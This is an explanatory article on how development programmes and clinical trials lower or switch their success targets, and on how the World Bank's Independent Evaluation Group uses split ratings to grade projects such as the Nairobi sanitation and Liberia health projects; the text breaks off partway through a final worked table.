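# Lowered success targets in programme evaluation

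## What is a success target, and what does it mean to lower one?

A success target is a figure that a programme commits to reaching by a stated date, such as a number of children vaccinated or kilometres of road built. Funders and managers can change the figure while the programme is running. If they lower it, the final result may fall short of the original figure but exceed the new one, and the evaluator has to decide which figure to judge the result against.

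The World Bank's Nairobi Metropolitan Services Improvement Project in Kenya, for example, had about $300 million in financing. Its objective, according to the World Bank's *Disclosable Restructuring Paper* (2019), was to strengthen urban services and infrastructure in the Nairobi metropolitan region. The project originally planned to give 100,000 people access to improved sanitation facilities, meaning toilets that hygienically separate excreta from human contact. The Bank approved lowering the target to 10,000 people in April 2017 and raising it to 14,000 in February 2019. About 49,000 people had gained access by the end. These figures come from the Independent Evaluation Group's *Reference Annex* (2024), a set of worked examples for the reviewers who check the World Bank's reports on its own projects.

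| Target | People | Result (about 49,000) as a share of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100,000 | 49% |
| First revision, April 2017 | 10,000 | 490% |
| Second revision, February 2019 | 14,000 | 350% |

The result is the same 49,000 people in every row. The project achieved about half of its original target and several times either revised target.

According to the Independent Evaluation Group, citing the Bank's own completion report, the first cut was made because the project changed how it counted, adopting the guidelines for a "core indicator", a standard measure that the Bank uses across many projects. This makes the case harder to judge, because a new counting rule can lower a target without making the project less ambitious. For example, the World Bank's *People using at least basic sanitation services, urban (% of urban population)*, an indicator in its public database, covers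 only facilities that households do not share. An unsigned list, *Sample Indicators for use in Urban Sanitation Projects*, includes another indicator specifically for community and shared facilities. A shared toilet block serving 500 people would add 500 to the second count and nothing to the first.

So the 49,000 may not be in the same units as the 100,000. If the new rule was so much stricter that 10,000 people under it were equivalent to 100,000 under the old one, the project reached the equivalent of 490,000 people, nearly five times the original target. If the new rule made little difference, the project reached only about half the original target. The Independent Evaluation Group does not describe the change in the rule. It compared the 49,000 directly with the 100,000 and marked the original target as not achieved.

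The generous explanation seems unlikely. If the target had been faithfully converted into new units, a project performing to plan would ordinarily finish near the new figure. This project was running years late and still finished at almost five times that figure. The second revised target was not much closer to the result, although the Bank approved it only 13 months before the planned closing date. It seems more likely that 10,000 was a low target and that the change of method explains only part of the cut. It is impossible to tell how large a part without comparing the old and new counting rules.

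### The basic terms

An indicator is the quantity a programme measures, in this case the number of people with access to improved sanitation. A target is the value the indicator should reach by a stated date. The original target is the one in force when the funder approved the programme, and a revised target is one that formally replaced an earlier target while the programme was running. The World Bank calls this formal procedure restructuring, and it can cover a project's objectives, funding and dates as well as its targets.

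The baseline is the starting point. The OECD/IsDB's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) defines it as the conditions before an intervention, or at the beginning of the period, against which people can measure change. If 60% of a town's households had safe toilets at the start and the target is 80%, the programme has promised 20 percentage points. A result of 70% then amounts to half of the promised improvement, although it is seven-eighths of the target figure. (People who control the budgets and schedules of large projects use "baseline" in another sense, for the approved plan of cost and time. Replacing that plan with a new one is rebaselining.)

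A shortfall is the gap between a result and a target, so it means little unless the target is specified. In Nairobi, the sanitation result was about 51,000 people short of the original target but met both revised targets.

A target is easily confused with a forecast, which is what somebody expects to happen. A target is what somebody has promised or what a funder requires, so the two can reasonably differ. A manager may expect to reach 60,000 people and still be answerable for 100,000. If the works fall behind, the manager should lower the forecast straight away to keep it accurate. Whether to lower the target too is a separate decision, and it belongs to whoever received the promise as well as whoever made it.

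In practice, programmes often set the target to match the forecast. The World Bank's Liberia Health Systems Strengthening Project had targets for the share of maternal and newborn deaths that hospitals would audit, meaning that staff would formally review how the patient came to die. In 2019 the project lowered the maternal target from 80% to 65% and the newborn target from 80% to 45%. According to the Independent Evaluation Group, the project's paper justified the new figures as "realistic estimates based on the current progress to date", which describes a forecast. Once a programme resets its target to what it now expects to achieve, hitting the target mainly shows that the forecast was sound.

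Monitoring and evaluation are also different jobs, although agencies usually combine them as "M&E". Monitoring means routinely collecting figures while a programme runs, such as the number of toilets or audits and the amount of money spent. Evaluation means judging what those figures mean, including whether the programme caused the change and whether the objective was worth pursuing. Monitoring staff can correctly report that a project is at 490% of its target, but it is the evaluator's job to ask how that target was set.

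The World Bank evaluates projects in two stages. Bank staff write a self-evaluation, called a completion report, when a project closes. A reviewer at the Independent Evaluation Group (2024) then checks the ratings from a desk, using the completion report, a few core project documents and an interview with the project's last team leader. Under the group's manual, reviewers are not expected to look for evidence beyond those documents. A reviewer who doubts a sanitation count therefore cannot go to Nairobi and count again, and will probably be unable to clarify a vague explanation of a change in method.

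### Four ways to lower a target

The most obvious way to lower a success target is to reduce the number, but a programme can also make the target easier to reach without changing the headline figure.

- A lower number: the Liberian project cut its target for auditing maternal deaths from 80% to 65%.
- A narrower scope: a project that was to serve five regions now serves three.
- An easier indicator or definition: a project that was to count people still using a toilet a year after the work counts people who received access to one.
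- A later date: the Nairobi project moved its closing date from June 2017 to May 2019, and then to March 2020.

The example of the five regions is the Independent Evaluation Group's own. In its guidance, the group also describes the third route more generally, as a move from outcomes towards outputs. An output is what a programme produces directly, such as a latrine or a training course, and an outcome is the change that the output should bring about, such as less disease or better teaching. Managers have more control over outputs, so replacing an outcome indicator with an output indicator usually makes success easier, even if the new target looks demanding.

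The later date is perhaps the easiest of the four to overlook, because the number does not change. The Nairobi works were to start in May 2012 and take five years, but most of them began late, according to the Kenyan newspaper article *Sh33 billion World Bank projects changing face of Nairobi, environs*, published by Nation. The Nairobi Metropolitan Services Improvement Project's *Reports and Financial Statements* for the year to June 2020 gave the end date as 30 September 2020, more than three years after the original one. An indicator that kept its original figure would still have had some 60% more time to reach it.

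Programmes tend to combine these routes. In the April 2017 restructuring, the Nairobi project cut the sanitation number and extended the closing date by 23 months. It also reduced the scope of its commuter rail stations, which lowered the number of people expected to benefit from living within a kilometre of one from 500,000 to 350,000. The explanation for this reduction was that exchange-rate movements had cost the project up to $30 million. The project also dropped its indicator for regular solid waste collection because it had shifted its attention from collecting waste to disposing of it. The Independent Evaluation Group notes that nobody added an indicator for disposal, so the project had no outcome target for solid waste.

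Some targets went up, so the changes as a whole were not a retreat. The target for direct beneficiaries rose from 1.5 million to 2.2 million people when the project added another town, and later to 3.2 million. The project reached about 3.5 million. The 2019 restructuring also raised the target for people living near all-season roads from 100,000 to 350,000, and the project exceeded that too. But raising one target does not make up for cutting another, since the people near a new road are not necessarily the people who were waiting for a toilet.

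A smaller number does not always mean a lower target. In a youth employment project in Mali, managers reduced a target for an entrepreneurship programme so that teams could enter its business plan competition, previously open only to individuals. Five people who apply together make one application instead of five. The Independent Evaluation Group classes this as an appropriate adjustment, unrelated to the project's scope or ambition. It takes the same view of an early education project in Laos that switched from absolute numbers to percentages, which showed more clearly how far coverage had improved. The Nairobi sanitation cut is hard to classify because it might belong with these cases if the change in method was large enough.

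A revision can also come before or after a shortfall is known. The Liberian project changed its objectives in August 2014 to add an emergency response to Ebola, before it had spent any money or had any results. It openly based its 2019 cuts on progress to date. Nairobi's first revision is closer to the second case. The Bank approved it on 20 April 2017, ten weeks before the project was due to close, and extended the closing date in the same decision because implementation was slow. The project's managers certainly knew by then that the works were late. It is less clear whether they also knew how many people would have toilets by June, because the Independent Evaluation Group gives no count for that date.

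### Three questions inside "success"

World Bank staff rated the Nairobi project's outcome satisfactory in the completion report, *Kenya* (2021). The Independent Evaluation Group rated it moderately satisfactory, one step lower, after a split rating, which grades a project against its original and its revised targets and averages the grades. Either rating could be called a "success", but that word covers at least three separate questions, and lowering a target affects the answer to each differently.

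One question is whether the programme kept its promise. This is a matter of accountability, which the OECD/IsDB describe partly as an obligation to report fairly and accurately on results, based on mandates and plans. To answer it, an evaluator compares the result with the original target, at the original date and under the original counting rule. Using a revised target would not answer it, because a revision changes the promise. If the funder agreed to the change, a programme that meets the revised target has kept a second promise, which is worth something, but the people who were expecting a toilet under the first promise may have had no say in the change.

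Another question is whether the managers responded well once trouble appeared. Here a lowered target may count in their favour. The OECD/IsDB define adaptive management as a structured strategy of learning, testing assumptions and adjusting actions as new information comes in. If a currency loss has removed some of the money for railway stations, building fewer stations properly is better than starting all of them and finishing none. The World Bank partly allows for this distinction. Its Independent Evaluation Group reports that it rates the Bank's own performance separately from the project's outcome, and splits that rating into the quality of the project at entry and the quality of supervision afterwards. A team can therefore get credit for rescuing a project that its predecessors designed badly. But the credit should depend on what the managers did about the problem, not on the lowered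 target itself.

The remaining question is whether the programme did any good. The answer depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the programme, and hardly at all on the target. Suppose 20,000 of the 49,000 people in Nairobi would have got an improved toilet anyway, from a landlord or another agency. The project's contribution is then 29,000 people, whether the target was 100,000 or 10,000. Evaluators call this the problem of attribution, and they try to solve it with control groups or, where those are impractical, with a reasoned account of what else could have produced the change.

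The World Bank's outcome rating combines the first question with the third. Reviewers start from the project's stated objectives, ask how far the project achieved them, and then discuss how much of the result the project caused. This is a reasonable way to grade many projects on one scale, but a project can do well on one question and badly on another. A programme may miss its original target by half, yet handle its difficulties sensibly and leave 49,000 people much better off. It is also possible for a programme to beat all its targets with toilets that households were about to build themselves.

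## Why does it matter when and why a target was lowered?

A target is useful as evidence only if the programme could miss it. When a funder sets a target before work starts, nobody knows how the programme will turn out, and a weak programme is more likely to fall short than a strong one. Halfway through, the managers know much more and can choose a figure they are almost certain to reach.

Suppose a programme promised improved toilets to 100,000 people, and its managers now expect to reach 60,000. Suppose also that the final result will equal this forecast plus a random error with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The standard deviation of the error, s, measures how far off such forecasts usually are. If s is 10,000 people, the result has about a two-in-three chance of falling between 50,000 and 70,000. The chance of success then depends on where the managers set the new target.

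| Revised target | Distance below the forecast | Chance of meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | none | 50% |
| 50,000 | one s | 84% |
| 40,000 | two s | 98% |

This calculation does not depend on how good the programme is. A programme that expects to reach 90,000 people and one that expects to reach 30,000 both have an 84% chance of success if each moves its target to one s below its own forecast.

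The error usually shrinks as a programme goes on, because more of the result is already known. Early on, s might be 20,000 people, and a target 10,000 below the forecast would leave a 69% chance of success. Near the end, s might be 5,000, and the same margin would raise the chance to 98%. So meeting a target that was lowered late generally means less than meeting one that was lowered early, but the date alone isn't enough to judge by. Nairobi's first cut came very late, but the programme also got extra time, which made the result uncertain again. To judge how easy the new target was, an evaluator would need the managers' forecast from that time.

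### How much a reported success is worth

Undisclosed revisions also make it harder to tell good programmes from bad ones. Suppose there are 100 strong programmes and 100 weak ones, and that strong programmes meet their original target 80% of the time and weak ones 20% of the time. If nobody changes a target, 80 strong and 20 weak programmes succeed. A reader who knows only that a programme succeeded can then be 80% confident that it is strong, up from 50%.

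Now suppose that every programme about to miss its target quietly resets it to one s below its forecast, and then passes 84% of the time. The 20 strong programmes that would have missed produce about 17 more successes, and the 80 weak ones produce about 67. That brings the totals to 97 successes from strong programmes and 87 from weak ones, and raises the funder's success rate from 50% to 92%. A reported success now raises the chance that a programme is strong only from 50% to about 53% (97 out of 184).

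Most of the damage comes from failing to disclose the reset. If each report stated whether the programme had reset its target, readers could separate the two groups. In this example, 80% of programmes that met their original target would be strong, compared with only 20% of those that met a reset target. That 20% is also the share of strong programmes among those that miss their original target when no targets are reset, so readers learn about a programme's strength from its need for a reset and nothing more from its later pass.

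The figures are invented, and how often programmes revise their targets is an empirical question. But the conclusion does not depend much on the exact numbers. If only half of the programmes about to miss their targets reset them, a reported success raises the chance to 62%, still well below 80%. If instead strong programmes recover better, and pass their reset targets 95% of the time against 70% for weak ones, the chance is 57%.

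The assumption about why the target was reset matters more. Suppose instead that a flood puts the original target out of reach for all 200 programmes. Strong and weak programmes alike would miss it, so keeping it would be as uninformative as resetting it to the forecast. A funder could work out how much construction time was lost to the flood and lower every target by that amount, without looking at how each programme was doing. If the adjustment was about right, strong programmes would again succeed about 80% of the time and weak ones about 20%, so success would be as good evidence of quality as it was before the flood. A target can therefore stay useful if the revision relies on outside information, but it tends to become useless if the revision relies on the programme's own results.

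### Clinical trials that switch outcomes

Medical researchers have studied this problem more closely than most. A clinical trial compares a treatment with an alternative on one or more outcomes, such as deaths or blood pressure. The researchers are supposed to name the most important outcome, called the primary outcome, and any secondary outcomes before the trial begins. If they choose after seeing the data, they can pick whichever outcome the treatment happened to do well on. When a treatment has no effect and researchers test 12 independent outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, they have a 46% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference.

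In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) measured how often published trials depart from their plans and how journals respond when someone points this out. They checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. For each trial, a researcher listed the outcomes in the protocol, the trial's written plan, using a version that predated the trial, or in a public trial registry if no such protocol was public. The researcher then searched the published report for each outcome. A second researcher checked the work and a senior academic repeated it. Each trial took between one and seven hours.

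The published reports correctly presented 76% of the 97 planned primary outcomes and presented 55% of the 818 planned secondary outcomes. They also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of 5.4 per trial. The team found discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials (87%) and sent the journals a letter of correction for each. The journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 of theirs. *The Lancet* published 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days, and the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* published all seven of theirs online.

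The 87% is the share of trials with undeclared discrepancies. Goldacre and colleagues treated a switched outcome as correctly reported if the paper declared the switch. They also gave no opinion on whether a discrepancy could harm patients, so the figure does not mean that 87% of the trials reached the wrong conclusion.

Several editors defended their journals. The *Annals* editors replied that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor or wrong, and that prespecification is "not an altar at which to worship". They re-examined the papers and found nothing that would change how a reader should interpret them. The *New England Journal of Medicine*'s editors said the journal lacked the space to print every secondary outcome, and that interested readers could compare the article with the protocol. *JAMA*'s editors regarded errors in a registry entry as mainly a matter for those who oversee the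 registry.

Goldacre and colleagues are a party to this dispute and chose which replies to quote, but their case seems stronger. The reporting guideline they applied allows researchers to change a poor outcome if the paper declares the change. Lack of space is not a convincing excuse when the same papers included five new outcomes each, and few readers will spend up to seven hours checking an article. The *Annals* editors argue more convincingly that a discrepancy need not distort a trial's findings. A 2015 systematic review, which Goldacre and colleagues cite, found eight studies of how switching affected statistical significance. Switching favoured significant results in half of the trials, which the reviewers thought was probably an underestimate because they often could not see all the outcomes that the researchers had measured.

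A simple count of changes can also mislead. In *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials*, 51 of 54 trials had at least one substantive change to an outcome, but the most common kind of change was a clearer or more detailed definition. Twenty-six had a high-impact change to a primary outcome. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* reports a major discrepancy in 76 of 285 gastroenterology and hepatology trials. In 32 of them, the researchers had measured the primary outcome at a different time from the one they registered, much as a programme might keep its target number but move its deadline. Explanations are often missing. In *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications*, 19 of 87 registry entries had a changed primary outcome, and the published papers justified eight of the changes.

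Two guidelines, both updated in 2025, set out what researchers should disclose. SPIRIT covers the protocol, which researchers write before a trial, and CONSORT covers the report they write afterwards. The checklist in *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) includes a precise definition of every outcome, stating what the researchers will measure and when, how they will analyse it for each participant, and how they will combine the results. It also includes a dated version of the protocol and a plan for telling the relevant parties about important changes. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion guide, adds that each new version should list the changes and the reasons for them, that the protocol should name who can decide on an amendment, and that an independent body such as an ethics committee should review substantive amendments.

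*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) requires researchers to describe in the final report every important change since the trial began, including any outcome they had not planned, with the reason and the timing. Timing matters because many trials are blinded, meaning the people involved do not know which patients received which treatment. A change cannot easily favour the treatment unless it is made after someone breaks the blinding.

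Hopewell and colleagues give an example of a change made properly. A trial had chosen death from any cause as its primary outcome. In a blinded analysis, the board monitoring the data saw that fewer patients overall were dying than the researchers had predicted, so the trial's planned size was too small to produce a reliable answer. The steering committee then added a second primary outcome, which combined deaths with hospital admissions for heart and circulatory disease. More patients would reach this outcome, which made the trial workable, but the board could not have known from the blinded figures whether it would make the treatment look better.

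Programme managers rarely have this protection. Most see their own results every month, and a programme without a comparison group has nothing to blind. The nearest substitute is to revise the target using information that does not come from the programme's own performance.

### Good reasons for lowering a target

A programme can have at least five respectable reasons for lowering a target: an outside shock, a wrong baseline, a budget cut, a mistaken design, and new evidence about need. The World Bank has its own tests for whether a change really lowers ambition. More generally, an evaluator can ask whether independent evidence supports the stated reason, and whether that reason is enough to explain how far the target was lowered.

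An outside shock, such as an epidemic, a war or a currency collapse, is usually the easiest reason to check, because other people will have recorded it. The evaluator needs the date of the shock, an estimate of the delay or cost it caused, and some idea of how similar programmes fared. A flood that closed the roads for three months can explain a three-month delay but not a two-year one, and it is a weak explanation if a neighbouring programme on the same roads finished on time.

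If the baseline was wrong, the target should be corrected in a way that keeps the promised improvement the same. Suppose a programme aimed to raise the share of households with safe toilets from 60% to 80%, and a better survey shows that the true starting figure was 45%. A revised target of 65% keeps the promised increase of 20 percentage points, while a target of 55% halves it. The evidence for such a correction would be the new survey, an explanation of what was wrong with the old one, and a final measurement that uses the same method as the new one.

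Correcting such errors can make the work harder as well as easier. In a hip trial described by Hopewell and colleagues, the researchers had assumed that patients' scores would have a standard deviation of 14 points, but a planned interim check put it at 18. They raised the sample from 120 to 214 patients so that they could still detect the same difference. An evaluator should therefore be suspicious if every baseline correction in a funder's portfolio makes the target easier.

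If a target was lowered because of a budget cut, the old and new budgets and the cost per person can show whether the reduction was proportionate. Suppose a programme with $10 million planned to serve 100,000 people and then lost $3 million. If all its costs rise and fall with the number of people, it can still serve 70,000. If $2 million of the budget goes on fixed costs such as offices, it can serve 62,500. The budget cut alone would not explain a new target of 30,000. In Nairobi, exchange-rate losses came to at most about a tenth of the financing, yet the project cut the expected number of people benefiting from its railway stations by 30%. That may have been reasonable if the managers concentrated the savings on the stations, but only the station budgets could show whether they did.

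A mistaken design is more awkward, because the mistake belongs to the programme. Planners may have assumed that households would connect to a new sewer, only to find that most could not afford the connection. The evidence would be the assumption in the original plan and the findings that contradicted it. Changing the plan is then good management, and persisting would waste money. But evaluators should still record that the programme missed its original target, since somebody approved the assumption and perhaps should have tested it. Reviews of drug-company trials, cited in *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, found that companies could have avoided a third to a half of their amendments by paying more attention to key problems in the protocol.

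New evidence about need can change what a target ought to be, however well the programme is running. If a programme plans to vaccinate 100,000 children and a census finds only 50,000 unvaccinated children in the area, the old target no longer makes sense. The evaluator would want to see the census and know whether the programme still intends to reach the same share of those in need. Lowering a target can also mean more work. In another example from Hopewell and colleagues, researchers running two linked eczema trials learned that patients might benefit from a smaller improvement than the researchers had assumed. They reduced the difference they were looking for from 3 points to 2.5 on a symptom scale. Because smaller differences are harder to detect, they had to raise the sample in each trial from 200 people to 303.

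Refusing to lower an unreachable target can also do harm. A programme may keep spending on the target when the money would do more good elsewhere, or its staff may neglect whatever the target leaves out. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes an English hospital that met a waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which did not count towards the target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and the true number was probably higher. There is no sign that this target was impossible to meet honestly, but the further a target lies beyond what staff can honestly achieve, the stronger the temptation to meet it in this way.

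### What managers do when targets follow results

The hospital was part of a national system of targets. From 2001, the Department of Health in England gave health service organisations annual star ratings based on about 50 targets, and managers who did badly risked public shaming and dismissal. By the end of March 2003, hospitals in England reported that virtually none of their waiting patients had been waiting more than 12 months for a planned admission. The share was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which used the star ratings.

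Some of the improvement was probably real, but Bevan and Hood found enough manipulation to make its size uncertain. A third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute target. Official figures for 2004/05 showed emergency departments dealing with 96% of patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey reported the same. Banning revisions to targets may therefore not solve the problem, because managers who cannot lower a target may manipulate the figures instead.

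Letting targets follow results creates a different problem. Officials often base next year's target on this year's performance, so managers who do very well get a harder target and have a reason to hold back. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Bevan and Hood quote the economist Alec Nove on Soviet factory managers: "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". They also cite research that found clear ratchet effects in the British health service's cost targets in the 1990s.

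If managers of a struggling programme know that the funder will reset the target to their forecast, they gain by forecasting too little. A manager who privately expects to reach 60,000 people can report 50,000. If results are normally distributed around the private forecast with a standard deviation of 10,000, resetting the target to the reported figure raises the manager's chance of success from 50% to 84%. The funder also loses the honest forecast it needed for planning.

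In *Thinking in Systems* (2008), the American systems scientist Donella Meadows described a slower form of decline, which she called "drift to low performance". People who see a gap between their standard and their performance normally work harder to close it. But if they let past performance set the standard, particularly if they notice bad results more than good ones, the standard slips. The gap then looks smaller, so they make less effort. Their performance gets worse, and the standard slips again.

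Suppose a service always achieves 90% of its target, and each year's result becomes the next year's target. Starting from a target of 100, the results are 90, 81, 73, 66 and 59. Every annual report shows a 10% shortfall, although by the fifth year the result is about two-fifths below the original target. Each revision looks small, and only a comparison with the original target would reveal the decline.

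Meadows recommended keeping standards absolute, whatever the performance. That would stop the drift and weaken the ratchet, but Bevan and Hood point out that a single target for everyone gives those already above it a reason to let their performance fall. They note that ambulance trusts aimed to answer only the required 75% of the most urgent calls in time. Meadows also suggested basing the standard on the best past performance. This would encourage improvement among people who care about the work for its own sake, but where managers fear for their jobs it would bring back the ratchet, because anyone who had one exceptional year would have to repeat it.

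## How does the World Bank rate a project whose targets were lowered?

When a project becomes less ambitious, World Bank reviewers use a split rating. They grade the project against both the original and the revised targets, then weight each grade by the share of the money that the Bank paid out while those targets were in force. The split rating is an attempt to avoid two problems. Managers may resort to waste or manipulation if a funder never revises targets, but a funder that revises them freely ends up grading projects against their own forecasts.

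The Independent Evaluation Group gives the method two aims in its May 2024 manual for reviewers. The first is to hold a project to the outcome it promised without punishing reasonable adaptation. The second is to reward teams that spot problems early and discourage a late "lowering of the bar", which the group describes as reducing a project's ambition to match what it has achieved in the field rather than to reflect a change in context.

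The Independent Evaluation Group has to apply the method to many projects, because it reviews the completion report of every finished World Bank project. The *IEG Annual Report 2025* (2025) puts the number at 307 in the 2025 financial year. A new format for the reports and reviews is due in 2026. According to the group's *FY27 Work Program and Budget and FY28-29 Indicative Plan*, it will have a modular template that draws text automatically from project documents, and a single computer system for both reports and reviews.

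### Deciding whether ambition fell

The reviewer first decides whether the project became less ambitious overall. If it did, the split rating generally applies, whether the project's funding rose, fell or stayed the same. If the project became more ambitious, the reviewer generally judges it on the revised targets alone. The reviewer can do the same for a project that changed direction without becoming easier, but the Bank staff who write the completion report have to show that the new targets were as hard as the old ones.

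An annex to the manual, also by the Independent Evaluation Group, lists typical changes and how reviewers should treat them.

| Change to the project | Split rating? |
|---|---|
| It aimed to reach 1 million mothers with basic health services and now aims for half a million, with the same funding | Yes |
| The Bank cancels some of the money and the project shrinks in proportion | Yes |
| The team picks a new indicator mainly because somebody already tracks it | Yes |
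| The team replaces a weak indicator with a better measure of the same objective | No |
| Work moves from one region to another where it is about as difficult | No |
| Extra money adds new areas, and the project meets its targets there | No |
| Extra money adds new areas, and the project meets its targets only in the old ones | Yes |

One strict rule is that the split rating applies even when lost funding explains the whole cut in targets. If a project loses a third of its money and cuts its targets by a third, its rating against the original targets still counts in the average, even though it could no longer afford to meet them.

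Other rules depend on why a team changed an indicator. This is hard to judge because reviewers must rely on the project's own documents, and few teams will write that they chose an indicator for convenience. Reviewers can still refuse to accept an explanation without evidence. In Nairobi, Bank staff attributed the lower sanitation target to a new counting method, but the Independent Evaluation Group split the rating anyway.

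Raised targets are simpler to rate. The Independent Evaluation Group's *Implementation Completion Report (ICR) Review Social Safety Nets Project (P155293)* covers a project to set up a national safety net and support the incomes of very poor households without enough food. The project raised one outcome target, and the reviewer did not split the rating. A single rating works well when a project meets the higher target. When it doesn't, judging it only against that target would punish the team for its ambition. For example, a project that raised its target from 100,000 people to 150,000 and reached 120,000 would look worse than if it had left the target alone. Splitting the rating when a project expands with mixed results partly prevents this.

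Reviewers split a rating only when a project's development objective or outcome targets are formally changed. A project can build fewer clinics than planned without triggering a split rating, as long as its target for improving health stays the same. This is reasonable, since the team may have found a better way to achieve the same outcome. A later closing date doesn't trigger a split rating either. In the annex's account of the Liberian health project, each of two extensions is marked "Ignore". A project that takes three extra years to reach its original target can therefore get full credit for reaching it, although the reviewer may mark it down for efficiency.

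Reviewers do not use the method when a project receives extra money but keeps the same targets. They should still treat the extra money as a possible sign of lower efficiency, because the project is spending more to deliver the same thing. They can also skip the calculation when the result is obvious. For example, a health and nutrition project in Laos met both its original and revised targets, so averaging the two grades would have changed nothing.

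### From results to a grade

When the split rating applies, the reviewer grades efficacy separately against each set of targets. Efficacy is negligible if the project barely achieved its objectives, modest if it partly achieved them, substantial if it almost fully achieved them, and high if it fully achieved or exceeded them. Both grades cover the project's whole life, so the split rating averages two assessments of the same final result rather than performance before and after the revision.

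Efficacy also depends on whether the project caused the result. If a project beats its target mainly because of outside events, the reviewer may rate its efficacy modest or negligible. If conditions got worse but there is strong evidence that they would have been even worse without the project, the rating can be substantial or high. This keeps projects from getting credit for good luck, but it doesn't correct for an easy target, since a project can be fully responsible for a result that was easy to achieve.

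The reviewer then combines each efficacy grade with two others, relevance and efficiency. Relevance is how well the objectives fit the Bank's strategy for the country and the country's own problems. Efficiency is whether the results justified the cost. The project gets only one grade for each of these, at closing. The combination produces an outcome rating for each set of targets, on a scale from 1 (highly unsatisfactory) to 6 (highly satisfactory). For a project with high relevance, the possible ratings include these:

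| Efficacy | Outcome rating if efficiency is substantial | Outcome rating if efficiency is modest |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Unsatisfactory (2) | Unsatisfactory (2) |
| Modest | Moderately unsatisfactory (3) | Moderately unsatisfactory (3) |
| Substantial | Satisfactory (5), or moderately satisfactory (4) if achievement of any objective was modest | Moderately satisfactory (4) |
| High | Highly satisfactory (6) | Moderately satisfactory (4) |

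The step from modest to substantial efficacy matters most because it can add two points to the outcome rating and moves the project from the unsatisfactory half of the scale to the satisfactory half. No fixed percentage separates "partly" from "almost fully" achieved, so the reviewer must judge which applies. Lowering a target can therefore improve the rating considerably if it brings the result close enough to the target for the reviewer to choose "almost fully".

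An inefficient project gains less from having its targets lowered. A skills project in Rwanda had its objectives or targets revised twice. Its efficacy was modest against the original set, substantial against the second and high against the third, but its efficiency was only modest, so its outcome ratings were 3, 4 and 4. The Bank weighted these ratings by the share of the money it had paid out under each set (9.9%, 70.2% and 19.9%), which gave an average of 3.9 and a final rating of 4.

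### A nutrition project in Nepal

The annex uses the Community Action for Nutrition Project in Nepal as a simple example. The project set out to improve people's nutrition practices and their attitudes. It later dropped the objective about attitudes, added one about emergency nutrition and sanitation, and expanded to new areas.

Reviewers rated efficacy modest against the original objectives and substantial against the revised ones. With high relevance and modest efficiency, that gave outcome ratings of 3 and 4. The Bank had paid out $4.8 million before the revision and $26.8 million after it, or 15% and 85% of the total:

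3 × 15% + 4 × 85% = 0.45 + 3.40 = 3.85

This rounds to 4, moderately satisfactory.

Nepal is a good example of the arithmetic but not a clear case of a lowered target, because the project added work as well as dropping some. It also shows how little the original objectives can matter. They carried only 15% of the weight, so no rating against them could have changed the final one. Even the lowest possible rating, 1 instead of 3, would have given an average of 3.55, which still rounds to 4. (This calculation is not in the annex.)

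### A health project in Liberia

The Liberia Health Systems Strengthening Project originally aimed to improve maternal health, child health and infectious disease services in selected secondary-level health facilities. It added an Ebola response in 2014, but this did not require a split rating because the Bank had not yet paid out any money.

Two later revisions lowered the project's targets. In January 2017, along with additional financing, the project added primary health care and care for newborns, and dropped infectious disease services and the Ebola response. It cut its target for auditing maternal and child deaths from 100% to 80% and set a new target of 80% for auditing newborn deaths. In April 2019 it lowered the maternal and newborn targets.

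| | Original | From January 2017 | From April 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target for maternal death audits | 100% | 80% | 65% |
| Target for newborn death audits | none | 80% | 45% |
| Overall efficacy | Modest | Substantial | High |
| Outcome rating | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Money paid out | $6.78 million | $6.22 million | $17.6 million |
| Weight | 22.2% | 20.3% | 57.5% |

The three ratings average about 5.1, so the final rating was 5, satisfactory. The project would have been rated 3, moderately unsatisfactory, if it had been judged only against its original objectives.

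The change in objectives explains more of this difference than the audit targets do. Reviewers rated maternal and child care in the secondary-level facilities as substantial against both the original and the 2017 targets. The original grade was low because the project's achievements were negligible on infectious diseases and only modest on Ebola. The 2017 revision removed both objectives and added primary care, on which the project did very well. Dropping the Ebola response was probably justified, because the epidemic in West Africa had ended by then. The annex gives no reason for dropping infectious diseases.

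The Nepal project followed the same pattern, with a modest grade for the objective it dropped and a high grade for the one it added. Two teaching examples can't show how common this is, and a project can have good reasons to change its objectives. The World Bank's earlier rating criteria described restructuring as an opportunity to include unintended positive results. But a team that can choose objectives after seeing results has the same advantage as a medical researcher who switches outcomes, and a reviewer who looks only for lowered numbers would miss it.

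The 2019 revision is harder to defend. The new audit targets were based on progress to date, which comes very close to what the Independent Evaluation Group describes as lowering the bar. The Ebola crisis had delayed the project, so some of the cut may have been fair, but the stated reason was progress, not the epidemic. The project earned a 6 against the new targets. A 6 officially means that a project had no shortcomings, and this one carried more than half the weight in the overall rating.

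As it happens, the 2019 cut did not affect the final rating. Without it, the 2017 targets would have stayed in force until the end and carried 77.8% of the weight:

3 × 22.2% + 5 × 77.8% = 4.56

This also rounds to 5, but only narrowly. (Again, the calculation is not the Bank's.) If the project had spent 30% of its money before 2017 instead of 22.2%, it would have averaged 4.4 without the 2019 cut and about 4.9 with it, so the cut would have raised the final rating from moderately satisfactory to satisfactory.

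### Testing the formula

The following calculations are not the World Bank's own. They apply its formula to a project that earns a 3 against its original targets and a 5 against its revised ones, as the Nairobi project did. If w is the share of the money paid out before the revision, the average is

3w + 5(1 − w) = 5 − 2w

| Share paid out before the revision | Average | Final rating |
|---|---|---|
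| 10% | 4.8 | Satisfactory (5) |
| 20% | 4.6 | Satisfactory (5) |
| 30% | 4.4 | Moderately satisfactory (4) |
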